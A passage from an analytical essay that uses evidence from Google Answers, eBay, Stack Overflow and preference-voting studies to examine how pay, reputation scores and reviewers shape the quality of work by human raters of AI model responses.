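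Price accounts for some of the last gap. Experienced askers who tipped had offered $19.04 on average, compared with $20.98 for those who didn't, and a lower price raises the number of words per dollar even if the answer is the same length. Answerers still earned more from the askers who tipped. After Google's cut of the price, they made an average of $23.56 from those askers, including a $9.28 tip, compared with $15.74 from the others.

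### Longer answers, fewer words per dollar

Regner also claims that effort rose once tipping became possible. The unadjusted figures don't clearly show this.

| | Before tips | With tips | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length, words | 480 | 620 | +29% |
| Median length, words | 330 | 349 | +6% |
| Mean price | $14.90 | $23.79 | +60% |
| Mean words per dollar | 56.0 | 51.8 | −8% |
| Median words per dollar | 35.6 | 30.0 | −16% |

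The average answer was 140 words longer in the second period, though the median hardly grew. The average price was also $8.89 higher. In Chen and colleagues' sample from the archive, each extra dollar was associated with about 13 more words. At that rate, the higher prices would account for about 116 of the 140 words.

Words per dollar is also a flawed measure of effort, because answer length doesn't rise in proportion to price. A 200-word answer to a $2 question gets 100 words per dollar, while a 2,000-word answer to a $100 question gets 20, though the second probably took far more work. When prices rise, the measure tends to fall even if answerers work just as hard, so the 8% fall is not good evidence that tips reduced effort either.

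Regner gets a rise by adjusting for the year, which puts answers in the tipping period at an average of about 75 words per dollar, compared with 56 before. The adjustment adds about 23 words per dollar to the average answer. That looks too large, because Regner's own regression puts 2006, the year with the fewest words per dollar, only about 23 below 2002, and the other years were closer. The adjustment also assumes that tipping had nothing to do with the decline over those years. The before-and-after comparison is therefore weak evidence that tipping raised effort, and the case rests mainly on the modest effect of an asker's record.

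### Why a promise did less than a record

Chen and colleagues found that promising a $10 tip had no significant effect on the length or quality of answers, whether or not the tip depended on the answer being satisfactory. They suggest that answerers took the promise as a sign that the asker was nice and did not count it as part of the pay.

A simpler explanation is that answerers had no reason to believe the promise of a tip. Each question came from a new username, so an answerer who looked up the asker would have found no tips and no earlier questions. Promised tips were also unknown on the site before the experiment. In the Munich laboratory, announcements were a poor guide to payment, since an employer who announced 10 more tokens paid only 1.2 more. When workers did more than the minimum, employers paid no bonus in 21% of cases.

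Even a believable promise of a tip might not have improved the answers much. A tip paid for any answer rewards an excellent one no more than a poor one. Tipping only for satisfactory answers gives answerers a reason to meet that standard but not to exceed it.

The two studies may be consistent with each other. In the field experiment, the estimated effect of a $10 tip was 169 extra words, with a margin of error from about 250 fewer to 580 more. Regner's regression implies an effect of 90 words for a reliable tipper, which is well inside that range and too small to detect with the experiment's 75 answers.

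### Discretion or a stated rule

An AI company can reward careful raters by letting a reviewer decide who deserves a bonus or by stating a rule in advance. The 2025 experiment with golden questions used a stated rule, which a rater can believe on the first day. A discretionary bonus depends on the rater's trust, and a rater hired through an intermediary for a project that may last a week has no record of past bonuses to look up. A company that wanted to use discretion could publish how many raters received a bonus on earlier projects and how much they got.

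Discretionary pay can reward work that no rule can measure. In *Fairness and Incentives in a Multi-Task Principal-Agent Model*, Fehr and Schmidt (2004) gave workers two tasks and tied the employer's profit to the product of the two efforts, so neglecting either task reduced profit. Employers could pay a fixed rate for each unit of effort on the first task only, or offer a voluntary bonus for the work as a whole.

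With the fixed rate, workers put an average effort of 8.95 out of 10 into the first task and 2.75 into the second. With the bonus, they made almost the same total effort but split it evenly, and employers earned 237 tokens a round instead of 67. Employers still paid no bonus in 45 of the 175 cases where a worker's combined effort was 10 or more.

Similarly, a company can count a rater's finished comparisons and check answers to gold questions, but it can't easily tell whether the rater thought hard about a close call. If the bonus depends only on what the company can check, we expect raters to neglect the rest.

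However, the employers in Munich could see exactly how much effort workers had put into both tasks. A reviewer of a preference comparison sees only which response the rater chose and perhaps a short explanation. Unless the reviewer repeats the research, the easiest way to judge the choice is to ask whether they would have made it themselves.

### Learning what the reviewer likes

A bonus based on a reviewer's opinion of the work pays the rater for agreeing with the reviewer. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) showed that subjective evaluation gives workers a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the model with a boss who wants to know some number and has a rough estimate of it. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can only reward an employee for coming close to that estimate. The employee then has a reason to find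 out what the boss thinks, which doesn't improve the boss's knowledge.

Suppose a reviewer prefers the better of two responses 70% of the time, and a rater does so 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. They will agree on 62% of comparisons. Checking every fact and always being right would raise the rater's agreement with the reviewer only to 70%, while ignoring the facts and learning to predict the reviewer's taste perfectly would raise it to 100%. If the reviewer likes confident answers with plenty of headings, each bonus makes this a little clearer to the rater, even if neither of them ever mentions it.

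Overcoming Bias objects that a boss in this model should hide their opinion, but real bosses with yes-men usually make theirs known. AI companies have a good reason to reveal some of their preferences, because raters need to be told what counts as a good response. Following those instructions is part of the job, but it is a problem when raters also learn preferences the company never meant to teach.

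Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval (2014), in *Ingratiation*, observed people changing their stated opinions for money. Students in Lyon gave their views on a painting, a piece of reggae, a carbon tax and illegal immigration. In each round, three of them took a short quiz and a fourth decided which one would get 10 points while the other two got 5. Before the decision, the three learned the fourth person's view on one topic and could revise their own. When their views differed from the fourth person's, they moved closer 56.6% of the time, compared with 31.6% when a computer assigned the points at random. The fourth person's discretion over pay therefore seems to have raised that rate by about 25 percentage points.

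Most of the students who assigned the points favoured the person with the best quiz score, but having opinions similar to theirs also improved a person's chances, so people gained by conforming. Similar opinions helped less when these students knew that people could change their answers. Charging people to change their opinions reduced conformity. When Robin and colleagues tied these students' own earnings to the quiz scores, ability counted for more, but similar opinions still helped.

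A company can prevent the simplest kind of copying by recording the rater's choice before the rater sees the reviewer's. But a rater who later learns which choices earned a bonus can still work out the reviewer's tastes over a few dozen comparisons.

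## Reputation scores and experience

Unlike a bonus, which depends on one piece of work, a reputation score stays with a worker from job to job. Google displayed every answerer's average rating, and Chen and colleagues found that this average predicted the quality of an answer, while the price and a promised tip did not. Their panel scored the answers without seeing who had written them, so an answerer's reputation can't have influenced the scores.

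| Sample | Answers | Change in quality per extra star | Extra words per extra star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | 75 | 1.36 (0.67) | 1,369 (434) |
| Archive | 125 | 0.74 (0.50) | 1,073 (614) |
| Both | 200 | 1.00 (0.40) | 1,144 (414) |

Standard errors are in brackets, and quality is in the same units as in the price results, roughly standard deviations. Askers rarely gave fewer than four stars, so most answerers' averages were probably less than a star apart. For two answerers half a star apart, the experimental estimate implies a large difference in quality, 0.68 standard deviations. But the estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval, 0.04 to 2.7 per star, barely excludes zero. The archive estimate isn't statistically significant, but it is well within the experiment's margin of error, so the two results are consistent.

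Chen and colleagues controlled the price of each question but not who answered it. Some answerers may have earned good records by picking questions that suited them, then picked from the experiment's questions the same way. The panel scored each question for difficulty, but the regressions don't include it.

### Good answerers or careful answerers

This result may arise because good answerers earn good ratings and keep writing good answers, in which case the score identifies them without changing what they do. Or answerers may take care because a bad rating would hurt them. Chen and colleagues favour the second explanation. They suggest that askers seek out well-rated answerers, and think better of their work when its quality is hard to judge.

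A buyer who wants to copy the system needs to know whether scores only identify good workers or also motivate people to work well. Scores that only identify good workers help only if the buyer acts on them, by sending more work to the best people or dismissing the worst. Google Answers had no way to assign a question to a particular answerer, though some askers named one in the title and other answerers seemed to respect the request. If people work to protect their scores, a buyer may gain just from keeping scores that workers believe will matter.

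An AI company could run an experiment to test whether raters do better work when they have a score to protect. It would score all its raters in the same way, assign them comparisons at random, and tell a randomly chosen half that their scores will decide how much work they get. If that half is more accurate, the wish to protect a score has improved their work. If the two halves are equally accurate, and past scores predict accuracy in both, the scores only identify good raters.

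The closure of Google Answers came close to such a test, because a reputation on the site was about to become worthless. But some answerers set up a successor, Uclue, and may have wanted to keep their reputations there.

eBay provided better evidence in 2008. Until May of that year, buyers and sellers rated each other, and a seller could punish a complaint. In the electronics sales that Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018), in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, examined, sellers answered a negative or neutral rating with one of their own 37% of the time, compared with 0.04% after a positive one. eBay then stopped sellers from giving buyers anything but positive ratings. Buyers could now complain safely, which made bad service riskier. Disputes fell by 17%, and low scores on a separate set of anonymous ratings fell by 19%.

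Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, followed about 15,000 eBay users through the same change. Buyers became more satisfied, but sellers didn't leave any faster, so Klein and colleagues concluded that the existing sellers had started to behave better.

Hui and colleagues disagree, mainly because they also count sellers who stay but sell less. Suppose a seller with 100 sales and 10 complaints a month drops to 50 sales and 5 complaints. Buyers have fewer bad experiences even though the seller is no better than before, and Hui and colleagues count this as selection. If the seller still makes 100 sales but complaints fall to 5, they count it as effort. By this method, weak sellers leaving or shrinking accounted for 49% to 77% of the improvement. When they applied the method to Klein and colleagues' data, they got 48% to 58%.

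Both mechanisms therefore seem to have worked on eBay, with effort responsible for between a quarter and a half of the gain. Selection should be easier with raters. eBay had to wait for buyers to avoid bad sellers, but a rating platform assigns the work itself and can quickly give a weak rater less of it.

### Upvotes and comments

For *Encouraging Online Knowledge Contributions*, Jiang (2024) ran an experiment on Stack Overflow, a free site where programmers answer each other's questions and earn reputation points when readers vote for their answers. Jiang selected 12,182 people who had recently posted a decent answer and gave about half of them, chosen at random, one anonymous upvote. The upvote was worth 10 points, and the median person had 51.

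Of the people who got no upvote from Jiang, 26% answered another question within three weeks. An upvote raised this share by about four percentage points, and the difference lasted at least four months. The upvote had less effect on people with more than ten past answers, raising their chance of answering again by 9%, compared with 23% for those with five to ten.

The new answers were neither better nor longer, though. Answers averaged 164 words, and people who had received the upvote wrote about 5 words fewer, with a margin of error of 9. This is weak evidence against the idea that people work harder once they have a higher score to protect. But Stack Overflow points mostly accumulate, since an upvote adds ten and a downvote takes away two, so one careless answer risked little. On Google Answers, by contrast, every bad rating could lower a person's average.

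Stack Overflow points also unlock privileges, such as the right to comment anywhere on the site, but these don't seem to have been the main reason people answered questions. An upvote that carried someone past the threshold for one privilege still made that person more likely to answer again, even though the next threshold was further away. Jiang also fitted a model of why people contribute. In its simulations, removing the privileges cut the share of people who contributed to 84% of its usual level, while removing the value they placed on reputation itself cut it to 26%. The exact figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions.

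Recognition may have mattered on Google Answers too, even though the answers earned money. Rafaeli, Raban and Ravid studied about 500 answerers over 29 months for *How social motivation enhances economic activity and incentives in the Google Answers* (2007). They found that comments from other users helped explain who took part, even after accounting for prices and tips. Raban analysed 523 answerers and about 52,000 answers from the site for *The incentive structure in an online information market* (2008). The prospect of a tip was the best predictor of participation for both frequent and occasional answerers. Comments and ratings came next for frequent answerers, while price and then comments came next for occasional ones. Both studies are correlational, and an interesting question could attract comments and answerers without either causing the other.

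Raters usually work without an audience. A company might keep more of them, at almost no cost, by occasionally telling them that somebody had found a judgement useful. Jiang's results give no evidence that this would improve their judgements.

### What answerers learned on the job

People with long records have also had more practice. Edelman collected more than 40,000 questions and answers, nearly everything posted on Google Answers up to November 2003, and counted how many answers each person had given before each new one. Ratings and tips both rose with experience. An additional 100 previous answers were associated with about 25 cents more in tips per answer, compared with an average tip of about $1.37 (counting answers that got no tip).

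This could happen without anyone learning, if poor answerers gave up and good ones stayed. Edelman tested for it by looking only at each person's first ten answers. If those who stayed had been better all along, they should have had higher ratings and tips from the start, but Edelman found no significant difference. The margin of error for tips is wide, however, so those who stayed could have started out earning 18 cents more per answer, when tips averaged only about 50 cents.

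The ratings in Edelman's data may be answerers' averages, which the site also displayed, rather than individual askers' votes. The data include a rating for 24,225 of the 24,290 answers, whereas Rafaeli and colleagues found that askers had rated only 63%. Two thirds of Edelman's ratings are 4.5 stars and just 1.4% are 5, which would be strange for individual votes but is about what one would expect from averages. If Edelman's software collected the averages, they can't be used to tell whether anyone improved. Tips are a problem for a different reason. The site had none in its first six months, so the answers given with the least experience include many that could not have earned one.

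The answers themselves provide cleaner evidence. Over the first ten, each answer was about 93 characters longer than the one before, starting from around 3,100, and answerers added roughly one extra link in ten answers. The estimates also imply that hourly earnings rose by about $2.80 within the first hundred answers, from $7.61 for a beginner. Across all answerers, the gain per answer was only a tenth as large, so most of the gain seems to have come early.

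Edelman's regressions compare answers at different levels of experience and don't follow the same person over time, which would be the most direct way to measure learning. Answerers probably still learned something, but it may have been how to please askers. When Chen and colleagues had a panel with no stake in the answers judge them, they found little or no benefit from experience after controlling for the answerer's rating.

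### Staying within a subject

Edelman measured specialisation by counting how many of the site's ten broad categories, such as health or computers, appeared in a person's last ten answers. The typical answerer covered about eight. Those who covered fewer got better ratings and tips, even compared with others of equal experience. Tips were 19 cents higher per answer for each category fewer. The doubts about the ratings matter less here, because an average rating can still show that one person does better than another.

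Specialists earned less per hour because they passed up well-paid questions in other fields. Edelman's estimates imply that someone who went from eight categories to three would see hourly pay fall from about $9.20 to $7.00 before tips. Dropping a category lowered the average price by 44 cents, or 33 cents after Google's cut, but it also brought in an extra 19 cents in tips, which made up for more than half of the 33-cent loss.

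Edelman suggests that Google could have improved answers by making people stay within their fields. That might have worked for people who had a field, but limiting a generalist to health questions wouldn't give them medical expertise. Some questions might also have gone unanswered.

An AI company can match raters to subjects more easily because it assigns the work, but it should expect the same conflict over pay. A chemist who receives only chemistry comparisons will have weeks without work, and will be tempted to claim competence in physics. With a higher rate for specialist work, or a guaranteed number of hours, the chemist would lose less income by being honest.

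Some evidence for matching comes from Wikipedia. In *Motivating Experts to Contribute to Digital Public Goods*, Chen, Farzan and colleagues (2020) invited experts to comment on articles and varied whether the invitation mentioned private benefits, such as citations of the expert's work. According to Jiang's summary of the research, experts tended to write longer and better comments when the article fitted their field more closely, though the study didn't randomise that fit.

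Reputation scores may need to be matched to the type of task as well. A study that Chen and colleagues cite found that people's track records on Yahoo! Answers predicted who would write the best answer more accurately in technical categories such as programming than in categories such as wrestling or marriage. A rater's good record on Python code may be a poor guide to how well they judge bedtime stories.

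### Why scores drift upwards

Scores lose their value if everyone has a high one. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a large online labour market where employers rate freelancers from one to five stars. The share of jobs that earned a perfect score rose from 33% to 85% in six years.

Better work may explain some of the rise in scores, but not all of it. Employers who called a job "terrible" in their written comments gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. Filippas and colleagues also trained a program on early reviews to predict the stars from the text, then applied it to later reviews. By this measure, about two thirds of the rise was inflation. For a time the platform also privately asked employers whether they would hire the person again. About 15% said probably or definitely not, while fewer than 4% publicly gave three stars or less. Of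 those who said "definitely not", 28% publicly gave more than four stars.

Filippas and colleagues explain this with a simple rule. After a bad job, an employer gives a good rating anyway if

c × Δw ≥ b

where Δw is the amount a bad rating would take off the worker's future pay, c is the share of that harm the employer feels, and b is the satisfaction of telling the truth. An employer might feel the harm because the worker could retaliate, or just because it is unpleasant to damage someone's living. In a 2019 version of the paper, Filippas and colleagues report that employers gave both reasons in the platform's surveys. Workers on this site couldn't take revenge with a bad rating of their own, since the platform revealed both ratings at once, but they could still complain or refuse to help later.

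A change in March 2015 helps to separate the two reasons. The platform began to publish the private scores, but only as averages updated after every five new scores, so workers couldn't tell which employer had given which score. Employers who feared only retaliation could therefore have stayed frank. But the scores began to rise at once, while the tone of the written comments hardly changed. The gap between the actual scores and the scores predicted from the comments grew by about 0.13 points on a ten-point scale, which is small, but it kept growing. Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers largely want to avoid hurting people, though they acknowledge that workers may also have started asking for good private scores.

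The reason rating inflation reinforces itself is less clear. Filippas and colleagues argue that once most people have five stars, four stars becomes an insult, so employers grow more reluctant to give it. But their basic model has only good and bad ratings, and in it employers grow less reluctant to give a bad rating as inflation rises, because it does the worker less harm. Suppose half the workers succeed 80% of the time and the rest 20%. If employers are honest, a worker's next wage is lower after a bad rating than after a good one by 36% of the value of a successful job. If hardly any employers report bad results, the gap is only 18%, because a good rating no longer means much. The argument therefore needs a scale with grades in between, so that four stars can change from a good rating to a bad one.

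### Whose approval a rater's record holds

Amazon's Mechanical Turk gives each worker an approval rate, the share of submitted tasks that buyers accepted. *The Importance of Worker Reputation Information in Microtask-Based Crowd Work Systems* (2016) contrasts this with Upwork, a marketplace for larger jobs, where workers and clients rate each other and clients can see periodic snapshots of a worker's screen. Approval rates are probably even more prone to inflation than star ratings. Workers on Mechanical Turk aren't paid for rejected tasks, and a buyer who can't tell whether a preference comparison is right has little reason to start a dispute over it.

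Companies that employ raters for AI training have other records to choose from, and each contains somebody's approval.

| Record | Whose approval it holds | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | The buyer who accepted the work | The buyer may not have checked it |
| Reviewer's marks | The reviewer | Rewards raters who share the reviewer's taste |
| Accuracy on gold questions | Whoever wrote the answer key | Covers only questions with a known answer |
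| Agreement with other raters | The majority | Penalises a rater who alone is right |
| Tasks per hour | Nobody who has read the work | Rewards haste |

A company can combine a rater's scores into a tier that gives access to better-paid work, or remove anyone who falls below a cut-off. Either method can raise average quality without making any rater more careful, but only if the scores are based on enough evidence. Suppose a company removes raters who get fewer than 15 of their first 20 gold questions right. A rater who is right 85% of the time has a 7% chance of being removed, while one who is right 70% of the time has a 42% chance of staying.

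The company can also hide the score from raters. This makes it harder for them to learn a reviewer's tastes, but it also keeps honest raters from finding out what they are doing wrong. Hiding the score doesn't necessarily make reviewers frank, either. The employers in Filippas and colleagues' study became more lenient even though workers couldn't identify them, and a reviewer who knows that a low mark could end someone's contract may also be lenient. Reviewers who never deal with the rater might find it easier to be strict.

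*Boomerang* (2019) describes a way to discourage lenient ratings. Workers get early access to new tasks from buyers who rated them highly, so a buyer who gives a mediocre worker five stars out of kindness is likely to get that worker again. An AI company could similarly send reviewers more work from the raters they had marked highly.

That would discourage kindness but not favouritism, because a reviewer may well enjoy checking the work of people who share their opinions. To detect favouritism, the company could have a second reviewer mark a sample of those comparisons without seeing the first reviewer's marks. If a rater scores 95% with the first reviewer and 70% with the second, shared taste probably raised the first score a good deal.

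## What satisfaction ratings measured

An answerer's average rating combined the opinions of many askers, and it predicted how an independent panel would score that person's work. A single rating was weaker evidence of quality because it reflected only one asker's opinion. That asker often knew less about the subject than the answerer did and was free not to rate the answer.

### Mostly five stars, or none

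After Google introduced tips, askers rated 32,429 of the 51,445 answers in Regner's archive, or 63%. The mean rating was 4.66 and the median was 5. If askers gave only whole stars, at least 66% of the ratings must have been fives, because each lower rating was at least one star short and the average shortfall was only 0.34 stars. With so many fives, the ratings can be used to identify terrible answers but not to distinguish good answers from excellent ones.

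The missing ratings were not a random sample. An asker who wanted to tip had to enter a rating first, so all 12,109 tipped answers had one, compared with only 52% of the others. Regner's regression implies that askers were roughly 13 percentage points more likely to rate an answer if the answerer had replied to a follow-up request, and about six points less likely for each extra $100 in price. Frequent askers were also more likely to rate. The number of words per dollar made almost no difference.

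Nobody knows what the askers who left no rating thought. If they would have given four stars on average, the mean across all askers would have been 4.42, and if they would have given three, it would have been 4.05.

Before tips existed, askers rated 58% of answers, with a mean rating of 4.39. Tips gave pleased askers a new reason to open the rating form, which should have raised the mean. But even if all the additional ratings had been fives, the mean would have reached only 4.44. The rest of the rise could reflect better answers, weak answerers leaving, or the kind of rating inflation seen on other sites.

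The thumbs-up button on a chatbot has the same problem. Suppose 70% of responses please the user. If pleased users click 2% of the time and displeased users 1%, 82% of the clicks will be thumbs up. If those rates are reversed, 54% will be. Collecting more clicks doesn't help, because the same people still won't click.

### Length, links and speed

Edelman tested which features of an answer were associated with better ratings and larger tips. The results for tips are easier to trust, because the ratings are probably averages for each answerer, not individual votes. An extra 1,000 characters, or around 170 words, was associated with about 12 cents more in tips, when the average answer earned $1.37. An extra link was associated with about 5 cents more, but only 1.5 cents among answers of the same length. Edelman notes that many long answers were long because they quoted extensively from the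 pages they linked to.

These regressions don't hold the price of the question constant. Regner found that when askers tipped, they gave about 23 cents more for every extra dollar of price. Expensive questions also tended to get longer answers, so some of the 12 cents probably reflects the price.

The associations with ratings were tiny. The chance of four stars or more was 0.08 percentage points higher for each extra 1,000 characters and 0.03 points higher for each extra link. The chance of five stars was about one point lower for each day's delay. If these ratings are averages, the figures show only that better-rated people wrote slightly longer answers and posted them sooner.

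Regner also compared people who used the site once with those who returned. Both groups had received 50.8 words per dollar in their first answer, but the one-time users had more often waited for it until just before the question expired, 30 days after posting. The delay, rather than the length of the answer, may have put them off, although people with unusual questions may also have waited longer and had less reason to return.

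Length was a better predictor on Yahoo! Answers, where the asker chose the best of several answers. In a study that Chen and colleagues cite, length alone identified the chosen answers with about 62% accuracy, modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing. John, Goh and Chua, in *Predictors of high-quality answers*, found that answer quality on the same site was only weakly associated with length, but strongly associated with accuracy, completeness, reliability and presentation. The two results are compatible because a complete answer is usually longer than an incomplete one, so askers who wanted completeness would often have chosen the longer answer without caring about length itself.

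Ratings also seem to have reflected how people wrote. According to *Self-presentation and the value of information in Q&A websites*, ratings and tips on Google Answers were related to the implicit ways people presented themselves in their writing, but not to the explicit ones.

### A panel with no stake in the answers

Chen and colleagues needed a measure of quality that didn't depend on the asker, and their procedure is a good model for scoring open-ended text. Their judges were 16 graduate students who had taken a course in library reference work, where each had answered at least a dozen real questions from the public. They divided 200 answers into two sets of 100, and eight judges scored each set.

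The judges first scored two practice answers and explained their scores to one another, to make each judge aware of their own standards. They were instructed to rely on their own judgement instead of trying to agree. They then scored the answers in random order, with names, reputation scores and prices removed, and did no more than 25 a day to prevent fatigue.

For each answer, a judge scored the difficulty of the question and then said how far they agreed with seven statements:

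- The answer addresses the question.
- It is thorough and covers every part.
- Its sources are credible and authoritative.
- Its links lead to relevant pages.
- It summarises the information in its sources.
- It contains only pertinent information.
- It is clear and well organised.

Judges gave an overall score from one to five only after scoring particular aspects of the answer. Chen and colleagues took this order from research on manuscript reviews in psychology, where reviewers' overall scores had become more reliable when they scored particular aspects first. The judges earned a flat $15 an hour, so they had no financial reason to agree with anyone or to favour any kind of answer. A flat rate doesn't reward care either, but the software at least required judges to complete the form before moving on.

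The reliability of the overall scores was 0.77 for one set and 0.72 for the other. Reliability here means the share of the variation in the panel's average score that comes from differences between answers, with the rest due to disagreement among judges. These figures are for eight judges together. A standard formula relates the reliability of k judges to r, the reliability of one:

reliability of k judges = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

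Working backwards gives a reliability of only 0.24 to 0.30 for a single judge. Two judges would have reached about 0.4 and four about 0.6. Although the judges were trained and followed a careful procedure, one judge's score still consisted mostly of noise and personal taste.

The sum of the seven statements was only as reliable as the overall score. The statements may still have helped by making judges think before giving that score. Chen and colleagues had no group of judges who skipped the statements, so they could not test this.

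The panel was fairly cheap. The judges took one to two hours to judge 25 answers, so a judgement cost 60 cents to $1.20, and eight judgements cost $5 to $10. That is still a quarter to half the price of a $20 answer.

### Whether the panel agreed with the askers

Chen and colleagues regressed the panel's median score on askers' star ratings for the 125 answers from the archive, and reported a coefficient of 0.847 and an R-squared of 0.93. R-squared normally measures how much of the variation in one score is explained by the other. A value of 0.93 would mean a correlation of 0.96, or almost perfect agreement.

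Agreement that close is not credible, because the panel's scores were too noisy. Random error limits a score's correlation with any other measure to the square root of the score's reliability. The panel's scores had a reliability of 0.72, which limits the correlation to about 0.85, so R-squared should not be much above 0.72 even if the stars measured quality perfectly.

Chen and colleagues almost certainly ran the regression without an intercept, which forces the fitted line through zero. R-squared then measures how much better the line does than predicting a score of zero for every answer. Most scores on both scales were well above zero, so almost any sensible line would have a high R-squared.

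Suppose the stars had the same mean and spread as in Regner's archive, and the panel's scores averaged 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.9. Even if the stars and scores were unrelated, a regression without an intercept would give a coefficient of 0.84 and an R-squared of 0.93. The reported result is therefore almost no evidence of whether askers and judges preferred the same answers. It supports Chen and colleagues' other conclusion, that the panel was stricter than the askers.

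The link between answerers' average ratings and the panel's scores is better evidence that the stars carried some information. Averaging over dozens of askers removes much of the noise in individual ratings, but not the effect of tastes they share, such as a liking for long answers.

### What an asker could not check

People who can easily check an answer seldom need to pay for it. Someone who asks for the first cookbook published in English can see that the reply names a book, gives a date and links to a library. To confirm that no earlier cookbook exists, they would have to repeat the research they paid for. Economists use the term "credence good" for something whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using it, and car repairs are a common example.

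Askers could see how long an answer was, how many links it had, how soon it arrived and how friendly it sounded. It was reasonable to give these some weight, since an answerer who had done no research would have struggled to supply ten relevant links. But they were also the easiest things for an answerer to improve without doing more research.

The panel had this problem too, but to a lesser degree. Judges with library training could recognise a poor source. But they spent only about two and a half to five minutes on each answer, while the experiment's questions had taken a library volunteer about an hour. Also, none of the seven statements was about whether the answer was correct. Their scores are therefore better evidence that an answer was well sourced and clearly written than that it was true.

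Raters who compare model responses are in a similar position. If a developer pays for five minutes per comparison and checking the facts would take forty, raters have to judge partly by appearance.

### Length and formatting in comparisons of model responses

By 2023, researchers had linked preferences between model responses to length and verbosity. In 2024, Li and colleagues adjusted Arena's public rankings for length and formatting. The rankings changed, but the adjustment couldn't show whether people were biased towards a style or whether better responses tended to use it.

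*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) is a broader analysis of votes on Compar:IA, a French government site where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. The data included 137,293 votes in French with a clear winner, of which 127,092 were usable for estimating the effects of formatting, length and language together. The table gives the results for a response that is one standard deviation ahead of its rival on a feature. The odds of winning are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing.

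| Feature | Change in odds of winning | Chance of winning an otherwise even contest |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| Headings | +6.8% | 51.6% |
| Lists (not significant) | +1.7% | 50.4% |

Each association is small, but a model that always writes in a popular style benefits in every contest. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the ranking for all the features, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. Adjusting for formatting alone moved one of Mistral's large models from 3rd to 24th.

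The figures for individual features are uncertain because long responses also tend to have more bold text and lists. A one-standard-deviation lead in length went with 45% higher odds of winning among short responses, but only 6% higher odds among long ones. We would expect this if voters wanted complete answers and short responses often left something out.

Bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds when users voted after one exchange, but only 3.1% when they voted after several. Formatting might impress people less once they have read more. But users chose whether to continue a conversation, so those who did may have differed in other ways.

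Removing the influence of voters' taste for style did not bring the ranking closer to independent tests of ability, as it should have if that taste were purely a bias. Across 38 models, the original ranking correlated at 0.72 with a broad index of capabilities, compared with 0.70 after the adjustment for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. The difference between 0.72 and 0.70 is well within chance. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the original and adjusted rankings side by side, and say that only an experiment that varies presentation while keeping content fixed could separate bias from quality.

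*Judging the Judges* (2026) reports a small test in which two people each compared 30 pairs of responses with and without headings, bullets and bold text. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time, which is consistent with no preference given only 60 verdicts. Four of five AI judges chose it 74% to 97% of the time on the same pairs, so a developer who replaces human raters with an AI judge may increase the bias toward formatting.

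In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers judge legal work written by Claude Opus 4.6. The model had been instructed to write versions at three levels of quality, which differed in matters such as depth and precision. For some tasks the lawyers compared two versions, and for others they scored each version against a detailed rubric written by legal experts. In comparisons they preferred the version meant to be better 66.9% of the time. The rubric scores put the versions in the intended order only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Comparisons were also quicker, taking a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for rubric scoring.

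However, the better versions were usually longer. Yang and colleagues therefore regenerated the weaker version in some pairs to make it the longer one, and collected 300 more comparisons from returning lawyers. They estimate that length was associated with about 66% of the lawyers' original advantage over guessing. Since that is more than half, this implies that the lawyers, on balance, favoured the weaker version when it was longer.

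If the same share applies to all the comparisons, the lawyers would have picked the better version only about 56% of the time between versions of equal length. That is close to the rubric's result, though length may have influenced the rubric scores too. The estimate assumes that nothing else changed when the weaker version grew longer, but a longer version might really have been better, because legal work often improves when it covers more exceptions. Even so, the lawyers' preference for longer documents may explain much of why comparisons looked better than rubrics.

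A developer could run the same test on its own raters by lengthening responses they had rejected. The additions would have to be padding, because raters might be right to change their minds if the additions improved the response.

### Whether experts judge better than other raters

The lawyers had a median of ten years' experience, so expertise doesn't remove the association with length. They also often disagreed. A lawyer's choice matched the majority of the others 66.2% of the time, although the lawyers generally saw different versions written to the same level of quality.

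Experts may still be more consistent than laypeople. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared the two groups on replies meant to give emotional support. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| What they judged | Two experts | Two laypeople | Average layperson and average expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far the reply soothes | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| How far it reframes the problem | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
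| How far it endorses | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.41 |

The figures for pairs of laypeople use a different measure of agreement from the others, but the gap is too large for that to fully explain it. Averaging helped, since the lay average came much closer to the experts than two laypeople came to each other. A company could therefore get some of the benefit of expertise by paying for several lay opinions. More opinions would reduce random error but wouldn't correct a mistake that most laypeople make, so the size of the benefit depends on why the lay average still differed from the experts'.

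Experts are less of an advantage on hard cases. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared how several groups labelled texts, including subject experts and attentive non-experts. Experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that language models labelled consistently, but only 60% of the time on texts that divided the models. Agreement among non-experts fell similarly. A company could therefore run several models first and save second and third human opinions for items where the models disagree. It would still need some checks on the rest, because models can make the same mistake.

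Raters' depth of expertise also matters. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), specialists judged long answers in their exact field, and people from neighbouring fields did the same. When an AI judge disagreed and gave reasons, both groups stood by their own judgement about equally often, in 15% to 17% of cases. But the people from neighbouring fields switched to the AI's judgement more often, while the specialists tended to treat the difference as a matter of opinion. The AI judge's scores also correlated more closely with those of the less specialised group. A company that tests an AI judge only against people with a general background in a subject may therefore overestimate how well the judge can replace a specialist.

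## Paying raters by checks against known answers

Checking a preference comparison properly can take as long as making it, so reviewers often have to judge a rater's work by its appearance. Gold questions avoid this because the company settles each right answer once and can then use it to check any number of raters. The company might mix ten gold questions into a batch of 200 comparisons and pay a bonus to raters who get at least eight of them right. How large the bonus must be to make care worthwhile depends on how often careful raters match the answer key.

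### What the company has to offer

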